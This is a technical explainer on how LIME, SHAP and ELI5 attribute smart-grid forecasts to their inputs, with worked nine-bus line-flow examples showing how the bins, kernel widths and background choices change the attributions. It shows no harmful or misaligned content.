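# What LIME, SHAP and ELI5 can and cannot tell smart-grid operators

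## Grid predictions and the idea of a local explanation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm 5") are software tools for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Each can take one prediction, such as a solar farm's output at noon tomorrow, and give each of the model's inputs a number for its contribution. The inputs might include the expected sunshine, the hour and the temperature. The tools are not specific to electricity. Researchers applied them to power grids because grid companies now forecast with models too complex for a person to follow, and the people who act on those forecasts are accountable for their decisions.

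The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Widespread deployment of smart grids is critical*, defines a smart grid as an electricity network that uses digital equipment to monitor and control power as it flows from every kind of generator to customers whose demand keeps changing. The US Department of Energy's *Grid Modernization and the Smart Grid* gives examples of this equipment, such as sensors that let operators judge how stable the grid is, meters that report outages automatically, and switches that route power around a fault. All of this equipment produces data, and with enough past data a company can train a model to predict what the grid will do next.

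### What the models predict, and who acts on it

Solar output is the best-documented case. Great Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), uses a machine-learning forecast called Quartz Solar. According to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*, the tool combines satellite images with weather data, updates every minute and forecasts up to 36 hours ahead. Control-room staff use it to decide how much reserve, or spare capacity, to pay to keep ready. *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (pv magazine, 2025) reports an estimate by the tool's developer, the non-profit Open Climate Fix, that better forecasts save the operator £30 million a year.

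A forecast's uses depend on how far ahead it looks. In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) describe forecasts within the hour as a guide for batteries, and those a few hours ahead as a guide for trading and reserves. Day-ahead forecasts inform market bids and the choice of power stations to start, while forecasts over weeks help to plan maintenance. Their best day-ahead models for a small plant in Porto, Portugal, had a typical error of 11.6% of the plant's capacity, about half that of a simple rule that assumes the same cloudiness as two days earlier. Wind forecasts have much the same uses, and *A Four-Dimensional Analysis of Explainable AI in Energy Forecasting* (2025), a review of 50 studies, lists market bidding, storage schedules and balancing supply against demand.

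Demand forecasts go to the organisations that keep supply and demand equal in a region, which in the United States are the balancing authorities. According to the US Department of Energy, they decide each day which generating units will be online in each hour of the next 24, based on forecast demand and the limits of each unit, such as how fast it can change its output and how long it must run once started. They run short of generating capacity if the forecast is too low and pay for capacity they do not need if it is too high.

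Operators predict line flows to anticipate overloads. A transmission line can carry only so much power, and when one line fails, its power shifts at once to the others. System operators therefore check in advance whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. The full calculation solves the equations for alternating current once for the intact grid and once more for every line that might fail. In *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, Rahman and Kekatos (2026) reduce this computation with a neural network. They trained it only on the intact grid, a synthetic Texas network of 6,717 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect), and reused it for every single-line outage that does not split the grid in two. Operators can use such results to adjust generators beforehand or to keep a plan ready for each outage.

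Machine learning is also attractive for predicting a loss of stability because it is fast. The large generators on a grid turn in step, and a short circuit that lasts too long can throw one of them out of step with the rest. The critical clearing time is the longest a fault can last before this happens. To find it, Hamilton and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends*, lengthened a simulated fault by 0.1 seconds at a time until a generator lost step, then refined the estimate in steps of 0.01 seconds. They did this for every busbar under many operating conditions and trained models to predict the results. The models use only quantities that operators can observe before a fault, which leaves time to redispatch, or move output from one generator to another. A related concern is grid frequency, which drifts when supply and demand are out of balance.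 In *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021), a model predicts indicators of that drift from load, generation and price data. A version using only information available the day before still predicted them better than the average daily pattern did.

Relays clear many faults automatically, leaving people to work out what happened. The model classifies each event, and the operator decides whether to treat it as a breakdown or an attack. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the two might differ: a physical fault may shift voltages, currents and relay states consistently, while an attack may leave the electrical measurements inconsistent with the communication logs. An alarm that reads only "malicious" doesn't let the operator check which of these patterns triggered it.

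Local utilities look for electricity theft, but inspecting every meter is not worth the cost. A utility therefore scores its customers with a model trained on past inspections, and its staff use the scores to choose which addresses to visit. A wrong score can send an inspector to an honest household.

### Accurate models that nobody can read

Many of these predictions come from tree ensembles or neural networks. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether forecast irradiance is above 400 watts per square metre or whether it is before ten in the morning, that ends in a number. A tree ensemble combines hundreds of these trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, grows trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. A neural network passes the inputs through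 layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights, which may number in the millions.

Tree ensembles are attractive largely for practical reasons. Khan and colleagues note that they need little data preparation, accept mixed types of input and train in seconds to minutes. Their main weakness is that they cannot extrapolate beyond their training data, which matters when a plant is extended or weather conditions are new. Neural networks do best with images, large datasets and many sites at once, but their advantage is much less clear for hourly tabular data from a single site. Rather than defaulting to the most complex model, it is therefore better to follow Hamilton and Papadopoulos's proposal to start with something simple, such as linear regression, and add complexity only until the model is accurate enough.

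For the critical clearing time, that process led to a black-box model, one whose calculation is too complex for a person to follow. A single decision tree with a dozen questions fits on a page, but five hundred trees whose outputs are added together are too many to follow, even though every question in them can be inspected.

Researchers often report that this puts engineers off. Kuzlu, Cali and colleagues (2020), in *Gaining Insight Into Solar Photovoltaic Power Generation Forecasting*, write that many utility engineers hesitate to deploy such models. Machlev, Heistrene and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques for energy and power systems*, link the reluctance to accountability, because experts in this field must justify their decisions and find that hard when they cannot say how a model reached its recommendation. However, *Gaining Insight* offers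 no survey in support, and NESO's control room is evidence that operators will use machine learning when it has tested well. Opacity is also not the only barrier to AI in energy. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* lists unfavourable regulation, poor access to data, missing skills and resistance to change among the barriers, and an explanation tool does not address most of these.

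### Local explanations, attributions and baselines

Operators can use only models that people can read directly, or they can keep a black-box model and compute an explanation afterwards with a separate method. The second approach is called post-hoc explanation. LIME and SHAP can do this for almost any model, while ELI5 does it mainly for tree ensembles and linear models.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over many cases, for example that irradiance matters most to a solar forecast across the year. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the forecast for Tuesday at noon is so low. The two can differ and both be correct, because temperature, for instance, may hardly matter over a year and still account for a good part of one forecast on a very hot day. Hamilton and Papadopoulos see a use for both in their field, with local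 explanations for designing emergency controls and global ones for planning and general operating rules. The tools described here are mostly of interest for their local explanations, although averaging the size of each input's contribution over many of these gives a global picture.

The number that a local explanation assigns to one input is its attribution. In SHAP and ELI5 the attributions have to add up:

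prediction = baseline + the sum of the attributions

The baseline is the model's average prediction over a set of past cases. Suppose a solar model predicts 40 MW on average and 12 MW for Tuesday noon. An explanation might attribute −25 MW to cloud, −5 MW to the hour and +2 MW to temperature. These attributions are in the same unit as the prediction and sum to −28 MW, the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They explain only why the prediction is 12 MW rather than 40 MW, so a different baseline would change them. LIME calculates its attributions differently and does not start from the average prediction.

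All of these numbers describe the model. If the model has picked up a quirk of its training data, even a perfectly accurate explanation will reflect that quirk. Khan and colleagues therefore advise reading attributions as properties of the model, not of the solar plant it forecasts.

### How the tools reached the grid

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME in 2016. It approximates a black-box model near one case with a model simple enough to read. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. ELI5 is a more modest tool, a Python package for inspecting and debugging models from common machine-learning libraries.

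Kuzlu and colleagues applied all three tools to one random forest in their 2020 solar study, which they describe as one of the first public studies of its kind. Within two years, enough work had appeared for Machlev and colleagues to review explanation methods across power systems. The 2025 review of 50 forecasting studies found that 62% used post-hoc methods, especially SHAP, but it left out fault detection. In *Explainable AI for harmonic fingerprinting and voltage sag diagnosis* (2026), Jopri, Sutikno and colleagues covered that area by reviewing 108 studies of power-system diagnostics, including work on tracing distorted waveforms to their source and diagnosing brief voltage drops. They identify four gaps between this research and field use: data quality, slow computation, weak grounding in physics and trustworthiness.

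### A nine-bus grid that can be checked by hand

The gap in physical grounding is hard to study on a real grid because nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation should look like. Hamilton, Stiasny and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* by using a standard test grid of nine buses and three generators, which is small enough that the correct explanation is known.

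Hamilton and colleagues generated 1,001 scenarios with demand fixed at 315 MW. In each one, they drew the outputs of generators 2 and 3, written PG2 and PG3, independently and at random between 0 and 500 MW, and generator 1 made up the difference. They computed the flow on every line with the DC power flow, a simplified set of equations that ignores losses and treats flows as linear in the power that generators inject. They then trained one XGBoost model per line, with PG2 and PG3 as its only inputs.

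The set-up is unrealistic because generators 2 and 3 together produce more than the total demand in about four out of five scenarios. Generator 1 then has to absorb the surplus, which a power station does not normally do. This does not matter for checking an explanation, because the physics is exactly linear in every scenario.

The line to watch runs between buses 4 and 5. Its flow, in MW, is approximately

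flow on line 4-5 = 140 − 0.361 × PG2 − 0.615 × PG3

The two multipliers are power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs). A PTDF is the change in a line's flow for each extra megawatt injected at a given point of the grid, here with generator 1 backing off by the same amount. Hamilton and colleagues give the PTDFs as −0.3613 and −0.6152 but do not print the constant. It follows from the one case they work through, in which PG2 is 15.0 MW, PG3 is 267.8 MW and the model predicts a flow of −29.9 MW:

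−29.9 + 0.3613 × 15.0 + 0.6152 × 267.8 ≈ 140

Physically, 140 MW is what the line would carry if generators 2 and 3 were idle and generator 1 supplied all 315 MW. XGBoost has no access to the formula for the line's flow, so it approximates it from examples, using trees whose output changes in steps. For this grid, the approximation is very close.

The minus sign in −29.9 gives the direction of flow. The paper does not state its sign convention, but the PTDFs for line 1-4 show it. Each extra megawatt from generator 2 or 3 lets generator 1 produce one less, so the flow from bus 1 to bus 4 falls by one megawatt, and the table lists −1. A positive flow therefore runs from the first-named bus to the second, and −29.9 on line 4-5 means that 29.9 MW flow from bus 5 to bus 4.

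This makes "higher" and "lower" ambiguous. Adding 10 MW at generator 3 lowers the predicted flow by about 6 MW, to −36 MW, even though the line is carrying more power than before.

The model's average prediction for this line is −102.3 MW. Its prediction for the case with PG2 at 15.0 and PG3 at 267.8 is 72.4 MW higher, and a local explanation has to divide that difference between the two generators.

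## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME fits a simple model, or surrogate, near the case and uses its coefficients as attributions. These do not divide that 72.4 MW between the generators. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a model far too complex to describe as a whole may still be close to a straight line over a small region.

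### From perturbed cases to coefficients

For data in a table, such as past generator outputs and line flows, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw several thousand artificial cases by changing the inputs at random. These are the perturbed cases.
2. Run the black-box model on each one and record its prediction.
3. Give each perturbed case a weight between 0 and 1, higher for cases closer to the one in question.
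4. Fit a linear model with few inputs to the recorded predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted cases count for more.
5. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the attributions.

The procedure uses only the black-box model's predictions, so it works even for a vendor's forecasting service whose code the grid company cannot see.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of a case x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

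explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, G is a family of models simple enough to read, and g is a member of G. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and πx measures how near a perturbed case is to x. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the complexity of g. Without it, the best imitation would often be a model as hard to read as the original.

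For linear surrogates, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed cases:

L = sum of πx(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each perturbed case appears in two forms. The black-box model receives z, the case in its original units. The surrogate receives z′, a simplified version, which for a text is a list of the words present and for a table is by default a row of ones and zeros (explained below). The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

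πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the two cases and σ is the kernel width. A perturbed case identical to x has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and to 0.02 at 2σ, so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, the complexity penalty limits the surrogate to at most K inputs. The user chooses K. The algorithm selects the inputs with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the surrogate on them by least squares. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbed cases.

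LIME can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant inputs, even when its accuracy is high. In an example from the paper that introduced LIME, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post, however, gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME would presumably also expose a fault classifier that had learned to rely on a substation's identification number. This kind of check needs only a rough idea of which inputs matter. The sizes and signs of the coefficients require more caution, because they depend on settings that the formula leaves open.

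### The library's defaults

Most LIME users use the default settings in its Python library. According to the LIME documentation's *lime package* page, the tabular tool draws 5,000 perturbed cases, uses a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, and sorts each continuous input into four bins.

The number of cases mostly affects random variation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of cases grows, so two runs on the same prediction become more alike. The kernel width sets how much distant cases count. Its default is 1.06 for two inputs and 2.7 for thirteen.

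Binning changes what LIME's coefficients mean. The library uses quartiles of the past data to split each input into four ranges, or bins, with a quarter of the cases in each. To create a perturbed case, it picks a bin at random for each input and draws a value from within that bin. The black-box model receives the drawn values, while the surrogate receives only a 1 for each input that landed in the same bin as in x and a 0 for each that did not. Each coefficient therefore estimates the effect of an input being inside that range rather than outside it, which is why LIME's charts carry labels like "PG2 ≤ 125" rather than just the input's name.

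If a user switches the bins off, the library draws every input from a normal distribution centred on that input's average in the past data, or optionally on the case being explained. The surrogate then receives the values themselves, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely an input typically varies.

Two other defaults matter less. The library fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks large coefficients slightly, but Garreau and von Luxburg found the effect of this shrinkage indistinguishable from zero with 5,000 cases. The library also shows at most ten inputs unless the user asks for more.

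### Two answers for the same line

Hamilton and colleagues explained their nine-bus model with SHAP, not LIME, so the LIME figures below were newly calculated from their PTDFs. The calculation assumes that the XGBoost model exactly matches the linear formula for line 4-5, which it very nearly does.

With the bins off, the surrogate is a straight-line fit to a straight line, and it recovers the slopes whatever the weights are. The outputs of both generators range evenly from 0 to 500 MW, so their standard deviation is 500/√12, or about 144.3 MW. The coefficients are the slopes per standard deviation:

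generator 2: −0.3613 × 144.3 ≈ −52

generator 3: −0.6152 × 144.3 ≈ −89

An extra 144 MW from generator 3 would lower the flow by 89 MW, and the same increase at generator 2 would lower it by 52 MW. Dividing each coefficient by 144.3 gives back the PTDFs. These numbers would be the same for any case, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

For linear models with quartile bins, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the LIME coefficient as the slope times the difference between the average value in the case's own bin and the average over the other three bins. Here the bins meet at 125, 250 and 375 MW, and their averages are 62.5, 187.5, 312.5 and 437.5 MW. Generator 2, at 15.0 MW, is in the lowest bin, and Generator 3, at 267.8 MW, is in the third.

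generator 2: −0.3613 × (62.5 − 312.5) ≈ +90

generator 3: −0.6152 × (312.5 − 229.2) ≈ −51

Generator 2 has moved from second place to first, and its sign has changed. Both answers are correct. The first gives the effect of adding output, which is stronger for generator 3 on this line. The second compares the present output with what it might otherwise have been, and generator 2 ranks first because its output is unusually low, while generator 3's is close to the middle of its range. An operator deciding which generator to adjust needs the first answer, while one asking why the flow is so unusual is closer to needing the second. An operator cannot tell which answer a chart shows if it has only two bars and two numbers.

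The bins themselves matter too. The library also offers ten bins, and a user can supply other divisions:

| Setting | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No bins (change in flow per 144 MW) | −52 | −89 |
| Four bins (default) | +90 | −51 |
| Ten bins | +90 | −17 |
| Five bins | +90 | 0 |

With five bins, generator 3 falls in the middle one, whose average of 250 MW equals the average of the others. The difference is zero, so the coefficient is too, even though this generator has the larger influence on the line. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same cancellation in experiments with a linear model of ten inputs, where going from four bins to five reduced nearly every coefficient to zero. They reasonably regard this as a defect, since neither the model nor the case has changed.

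### What counts as near

LIME is local only because it gives more weight to cases closer to the one being explained. When inputs are binned, the distance between two cases is the number of inputs that fall in different bins. Generator 3 outputs of 251 MW and 374 MW are therefore at zero distance from each other, even though the predicted flow differs by 76 MW, while outputs of 249 MW and 251 MW count as different. If generator 3's output dropped from 267.8 MW to 249 MW, the case would cross into the second bin and the generator's coefficient would jump from −51 to +51.

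The default weights also fall off slowly with distance from x. The library's kernel divides by 2σ² instead of σ², so with two inputs a perturbed case that shares one bin with x has a weight of 0.64 and a case that shares none has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a case that shares both. The weight for a case that shares no bins is 0.41 for any number of inputs, because the default width grows with their number. The default explanation is therefore only mildly local. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for wide kernels the coefficient approaches the average prediction when the input is in its present bin minus the average prediction when it is not, with all the other inputs varying over their whole range.

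Narrowing the kernel to fix this creates other problems. As the width approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to cases in the same bins as x, so the surrogate has nothing to compare them with and every coefficient shrinks to zero. At intermediate widths, coefficients can change sign. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified LIME on a model equal to ten times the first input minus ten times the second. At a width of 1 the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two inputs have equal influence, and at 0.53 the second input disappeared from the explanation. They later found that the width does not affect the coefficients that default LIME gives for a linear model. This problem therefore doesn't affect the nine-bus figures, but it can affect explanations of forecasts from a real forest or neural network.

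*Regional Explanations* (2026) compares LIME's coefficients at two slightly different kernel widths for a random forest trained on German credit data with 20 inputs. One coefficient in five changed sign. A grid dataset might be more or less sensitive, but there is no reason to expect it to be unaffected. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sensibly concludes that the choice of neighbourhood is a modelling assumption, so an explanation reported without its kernel width and bins is incomplete.

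### Perturbed cases the grid would never produce

LIME draws each input separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, the perturbed cases don't preserve any relationships between inputs in the past data. For a solar forecast, this produces cases with strong sunshine at midnight, and the surrogate is fitted partly to the model's predictions for them. MAPLE, an older variant, avoids inventing cases by weighting real training cases according to how a tree ensemble groups them.

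The two generators in the nine-bus example are independent, so that problem does not arise there, but a milder version does when the bins are off. LIME then draws from a normal distribution, which has no limits, and about one draw in twelve for each generator lies below 0 or above 500 MW. The linear formula continues into that region, but a tree ensemble has no splits there, so its prediction stays flat. With the default settings, about 9% of the weight for generator 2 lies below zero because the case is at 15 MW. The surrogate averages the flat stretches with the true slope, so LIME run on the XGBoost model should give about −47 for generator 2 instead of −52. Centring the draws on the case to make the explanation more local would put 44% of the weight below zero and change the figure to about −29, even though the grid's physics is the same.

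### When the surrogate fits badly

A linear surrogate can only describe a model that is roughly linear over the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring how well the surrogate imitates the model on the perturbed cases and showing the result to the user. The usual measure is the local R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 means the surrogate imitates the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

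For line 4-5 without bins, the local R² is close to 1. With quartile bins it is only about 0.25, by the same arithmetic that gives the coefficients. The surrogate knows whether each generator is in its bin and nothing else, which is too little information to reproduce a straight line. Its own prediction for the case starts from −114 MW, the average flow when both generators are outside their present bins, and adds the two coefficients:

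−114 + 90 − 51 = −75 MW

The black-box model predicts −29.9 MW. The default explanation therefore accounts for a flow 45 MW away from the one the operator is looking at, even though this grid has the simplest kind of model. *Explaining the Explainer* predicted such a mismatch, finding that the surrogate's error at the case being explained is generally not zero, even when the black-box model is linear.

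Bins can improve the fit. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran LIME on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Across 120 people, the median local R² was 0.545 without bins and about 0.62 with them. A forest's output tends to level off at high and low values of an input, and bins may describe that better than a single slope. But even with bins, the median fit left more than a third of the variation unexplained, and without them one explanation in five had an R² below 0.5.

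The library computes the local R² and the surrogate's prediction along with each explanation, so a control room could display both. Kuzlu and colleagues describe LIME's display for their solar forecasts as having three parts, the prediction, the contributions and the input values, and R² is not among them. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for energy systems, measures LIME's quality by the local R² but averages it over all test cases. That average is useful for choosing settings, but an operator can't tell from it whether a particular explanation is poor.

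### Recent variants

Researchers have proposed many repairs to LIME, most of which replace one step of the procedure. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) changes two steps with its method, HF-LIME, which draws the perturbed cases from a ball around x to keep them close and fits a surrogate made of straight segments that can bend where the model bends. The paper reports that, for three types of classifier on small public datasets, HF-LIME's error was lower and varied less from case to case than that of LIME at its default kernel width.

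Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, keep the random perturbations and replace only the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the weighted cases, then convert it into a small neural network with the same branches and train it further, which makes the tree's abrupt splits gradual. On benchmark tables, this surrogate matched the black-box model more closely than the usual ones did but required more computation. The user can still trace a path through the branches, though that takes more effort than reading a list of coefficients.

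Neither method removes the need to choose a neighbourhood, and a more flexible surrogate loses some of the simplicity that is the reason for using one. It seems better to run LIME with and without bins first, check the local R² of each fit, and turn to a more flexible surrogate only if both are poor. For line 4-5, running LIME both ways would have been enough, because the fit without bins is nearly perfect and its coefficients convert directly into the PTDFs that engineers already use.

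## SHAP: sharing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP divides the 72.4 MW exactly between the two generators. It starts from −102.3 MW, the model's average prediction for line 4-5 when both generators' outputs are treated as unknown, and then reveals the outputs one at a time. Each generator's share is the change in the average prediction when its output becomes known. That change can depend on which outputs are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order to get the Shapley value.

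### Two inputs, two orders

Hamilton and colleagues' figures give two paths from the baseline to the prediction:

generator 3 first: −102.3 → −112.5 → −29.9

generator 2 first: −102.3 → −19.7 → −29.9

In both orders, generator 3 lowers the prediction by 10.2 MW and generator 2 raises it by 82.6 MW. The order makes no difference here because the model is very nearly linear, so one generator's effect does not depend on the other's output.

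In most black-box models it does. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use a tiny decision tree that scores the risk of a disease. The score is 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 20. Learning that a patient has a fever raises the average to 40, because half the patients with a fever also have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the two orders give:

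| Order | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | +20 | +40 |
| Cough first | +40 | +20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +30 | +30 |

The symptom added last gets more credit for the prediction, so SHAP averages over all possible orders to keep the order from affecting the result. The same would be true of a model that raises an alarm only when demand is high and a line is out of service.

For any number of inputs M, the Shapley value of input i is

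φi = sum over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

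The number of sets doubles with every added input. Khan and colleagues' fuller solar model has 21 inputs and so 2,097,152 sets, which is why SHAP methods for most models try to avoid going through every set.

### What the axioms guarantee

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

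- **Local accuracy:** the baseline plus the attributions equals the prediction.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

Local accuracy is the most useful of these properties in a control room. The bars on a SHAP chart add up to the whole gap between the average and the forecast, whereas LIME's default explanation of the same flow was off by 45 MW. The SHAP library can check this sum automatically.

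The sum may not be in the unit the user expects, however. According to the SHAP documentation, attributions for an XGBoost classifier are by default in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the event occurs. An attribution of +2 raises a fault probability from 5% to 27% when the starting log-odds are −3, and from 50% to 88% when they are zero, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. The library can give attributions in probabilities instead if the user supplies background data.

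An older shortcut for trees, due to Ando Saabas, lacks consistency because it reveals the inputs only in the order the tree tests them. The tree above tests fever first, so the shortcut gives fever 20 and cough 40. Lundberg and colleagues then change the model by adding 10 points for any patient with a cough, and the new tree tests cough first. The shortcut now gives fever 40 and cough only 25, even though cough matters more than before. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

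Some evidence also suggests that people find the Shapley division natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. Lundberg and Lee found a similar preference in two earlier studies with 30 and 52 people. These participants, however, were dividing credit in models simple enough to describe in a sentence or two. Their answers suggest that the division seems fair, but do not show that it helps an engineer with a forecast from several hundred trees.

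The uniqueness proof also takes v(S) as given. Someone has to define the average prediction when some inputs are unknown, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

### Leaving an input out

Most models cannot run with an input missing. A line-flow model trained on two generator outputs needs both numbers, so when SHAP treats one as unknown, it fills the gap from background data, a sample of past cases.

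Suppose the background is 100 past scenarios and only generator 3's output is known. SHAP sets generator 3 to 267.8 MW in all 100, leaves generator 2's output as it was in each, and averages the model's predictions for these 100 cases. When neither output is known, SHAP averages the predictions for the 100 original scenarios to get the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) slightly differently, as the average prediction over cases in which the known inputs really have those values. They get the simpler procedure by assuming the inputs are independent. The two definitions agree for generators 2 and 3, whose outputs Hamilton and colleagues drew separately, but not for inputs that vary together, such as sunshine and the hour.

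The background can contain real or artificial cases. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems and, for larger ones, either a single reference case or a summary made by clustering. A single reference reduces computation because the model then runs only once for each set of known inputs. But *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the attributions are highly sensitive to the choice of reference, and that tabular data rarely offer a neutral one. In a solar model, for example, a row of zeros might represent midnight, in darkness, at freezing point.

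*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a random sample of past cases approximates the attributions for the full training data, while a set of cluster centres defines a different background and therefore different attributions. More computing time would not remove the difference that clustering introduces.

*RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing between the training data and the full dataset as the background makes little difference, provided that the two have the same distribution. It also cites earlier work in which a heavily skewed or manipulated background distorted explanations substantially. A grid company could accidentally use a skewed background, for example by explaining January's demand forecasts against a sample from July.

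### The nine-bus case with three baselines

For a linear model with independent inputs, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

attribution = weight × (input's value − input's background average)

The weights for line 4-5 are the PTDFs. Hamilton and colleagues do not report the average outputs, but their attributions imply about 243.6 MW for generator 2 and 251.2 MW for generator 3, close to the 250 MW expected from random draws between 0 and 500:

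generator 2: −0.3613 × (15.0 − 243.6) ≈ +82.6

generator 3: −0.6152 × (267.8 − 251.2) ≈ −10.2

Generator 3 gets a small attribution because its output is close to its average of 251.2 MW. At exactly that average it would get zero, even though its PTDF is larger than generator 2's. The ranking reverses over the whole dataset, where Hamilton and colleagues find generator 3 more important. By the formula, generator 3's attributions would average about 77 MW in size and generator 2's about 45 MW.

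(Lundberg and Lee's printed version of this rule gives the baseline as the model's constant term, and Hamilton and colleagues repeat it. That must be a slip. For line 4-5 the constant is about 140 MW, and adding the attributions to it would give a flow of about 213 MW instead of −29.9. The worked figures correctly start from the average prediction.)

The average scenario is also an odd thing to compare with. Generators 2 and 3 together produce about 495 MW in it, so generator 1 has to absorb 180 MW. An operator would more naturally compare the case with a normal schedule, and the standard data for this grid include one. PETSc's *case9.m*, a copy of those data distributed with a numerical software library, puts generator 2 at 163 MW and generator 3 at 85 MW, which leaves 67 MW for generator 1. The table applies the linear formula to the same prediction with that schedule as the baseline, and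 also with a row of zeros:

| Background | Baseline | Generator 2 | Generator 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scenario (Hamilton and colleagues) | −102.3 | +82.6 | −10.2 | −29.9 |
| Standard schedule | +29.1 | +53.5 | −112.5 | −29.9 |
| Both generators at zero | +140.3 | −5.4 | −164.8 | −29.9 |

Every row adds up and satisfies all three properties. Yet generator 2 contributes the most by far in the first row, comes a distant second in the next and has the opposite sign in the last, even though the model, the case and the prediction are the same throughout. Comparing with the schedule seems most useful to an operator, who knows what the grid looks like in that state and can ask what has changed since. A SHAP chart should at least name its background, because the base value does not identify it.

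The standard schedule also shows how averaging over orders can hide large effects. A line's loading depends on the size of the flow, not its direction, and by that measure almost nothing has happened. The line carried 29.1 MW one way and now carries 29.9 MW the other way. Suppose a model predicted this loading instead of the signed flow. Generator 2's change alone would raise the loading from 29.1 to 82.6 MW, and generator 3's change alone would raise it to 83.4 MW. Made together, they nearly cancel:

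| Order | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator 2 first | +53.5 | −52.7 |
| Generator 3 first | −53.5 | +54.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.0 | +0.8 |

The attributions add up to the 0.8 MW change in loading, as they must. But someone who sees a zero for generator 2 might conclude that its output doesn't matter to this line, even though returning only that generator to schedule would nearly triple the loading. The library can compute SHAP interaction values, which separate such joint effects from each input's own effect and which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles. These values form a table for each prediction instead of a list.

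### Four ways to compute the values

**KernelSHAP** works on any model, because it needs only the model's predictions and some background data. It uses the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME but weights each set of known inputs by its size, not by closeness to the case:

weight = (M − 1) / [ (number of sets of that size) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

With four inputs, a set of one or three known inputs has weight 0.25, and a set of two has weight 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the fit must match the baseline and the prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that the coefficients of this fit are the Shapley values.

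KernelSHAP's result is exact only if it runs every set. The R package in R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* does so for up to eight inputs, or 256 sets. With more inputs, it has to sample. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the estimates converge on the true values as the sample approaches the full number of sets, but with many inputs the sample is usually far smaller. For 21 inputs, the SHAP library's default is 2,090 samples, about one in a thousand of the possible sets. Running each sample against 100 background rows takes about 209,000 predictions for a single explanation.

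Since version 0.47, the Python library has also by default selected ten inputs and fitted only those, which could mislead too. With 21 inputs, at least eleven therefore get an attribution of zero and their share goes to the selected ones, so a zero may mean only that an input was not selected.

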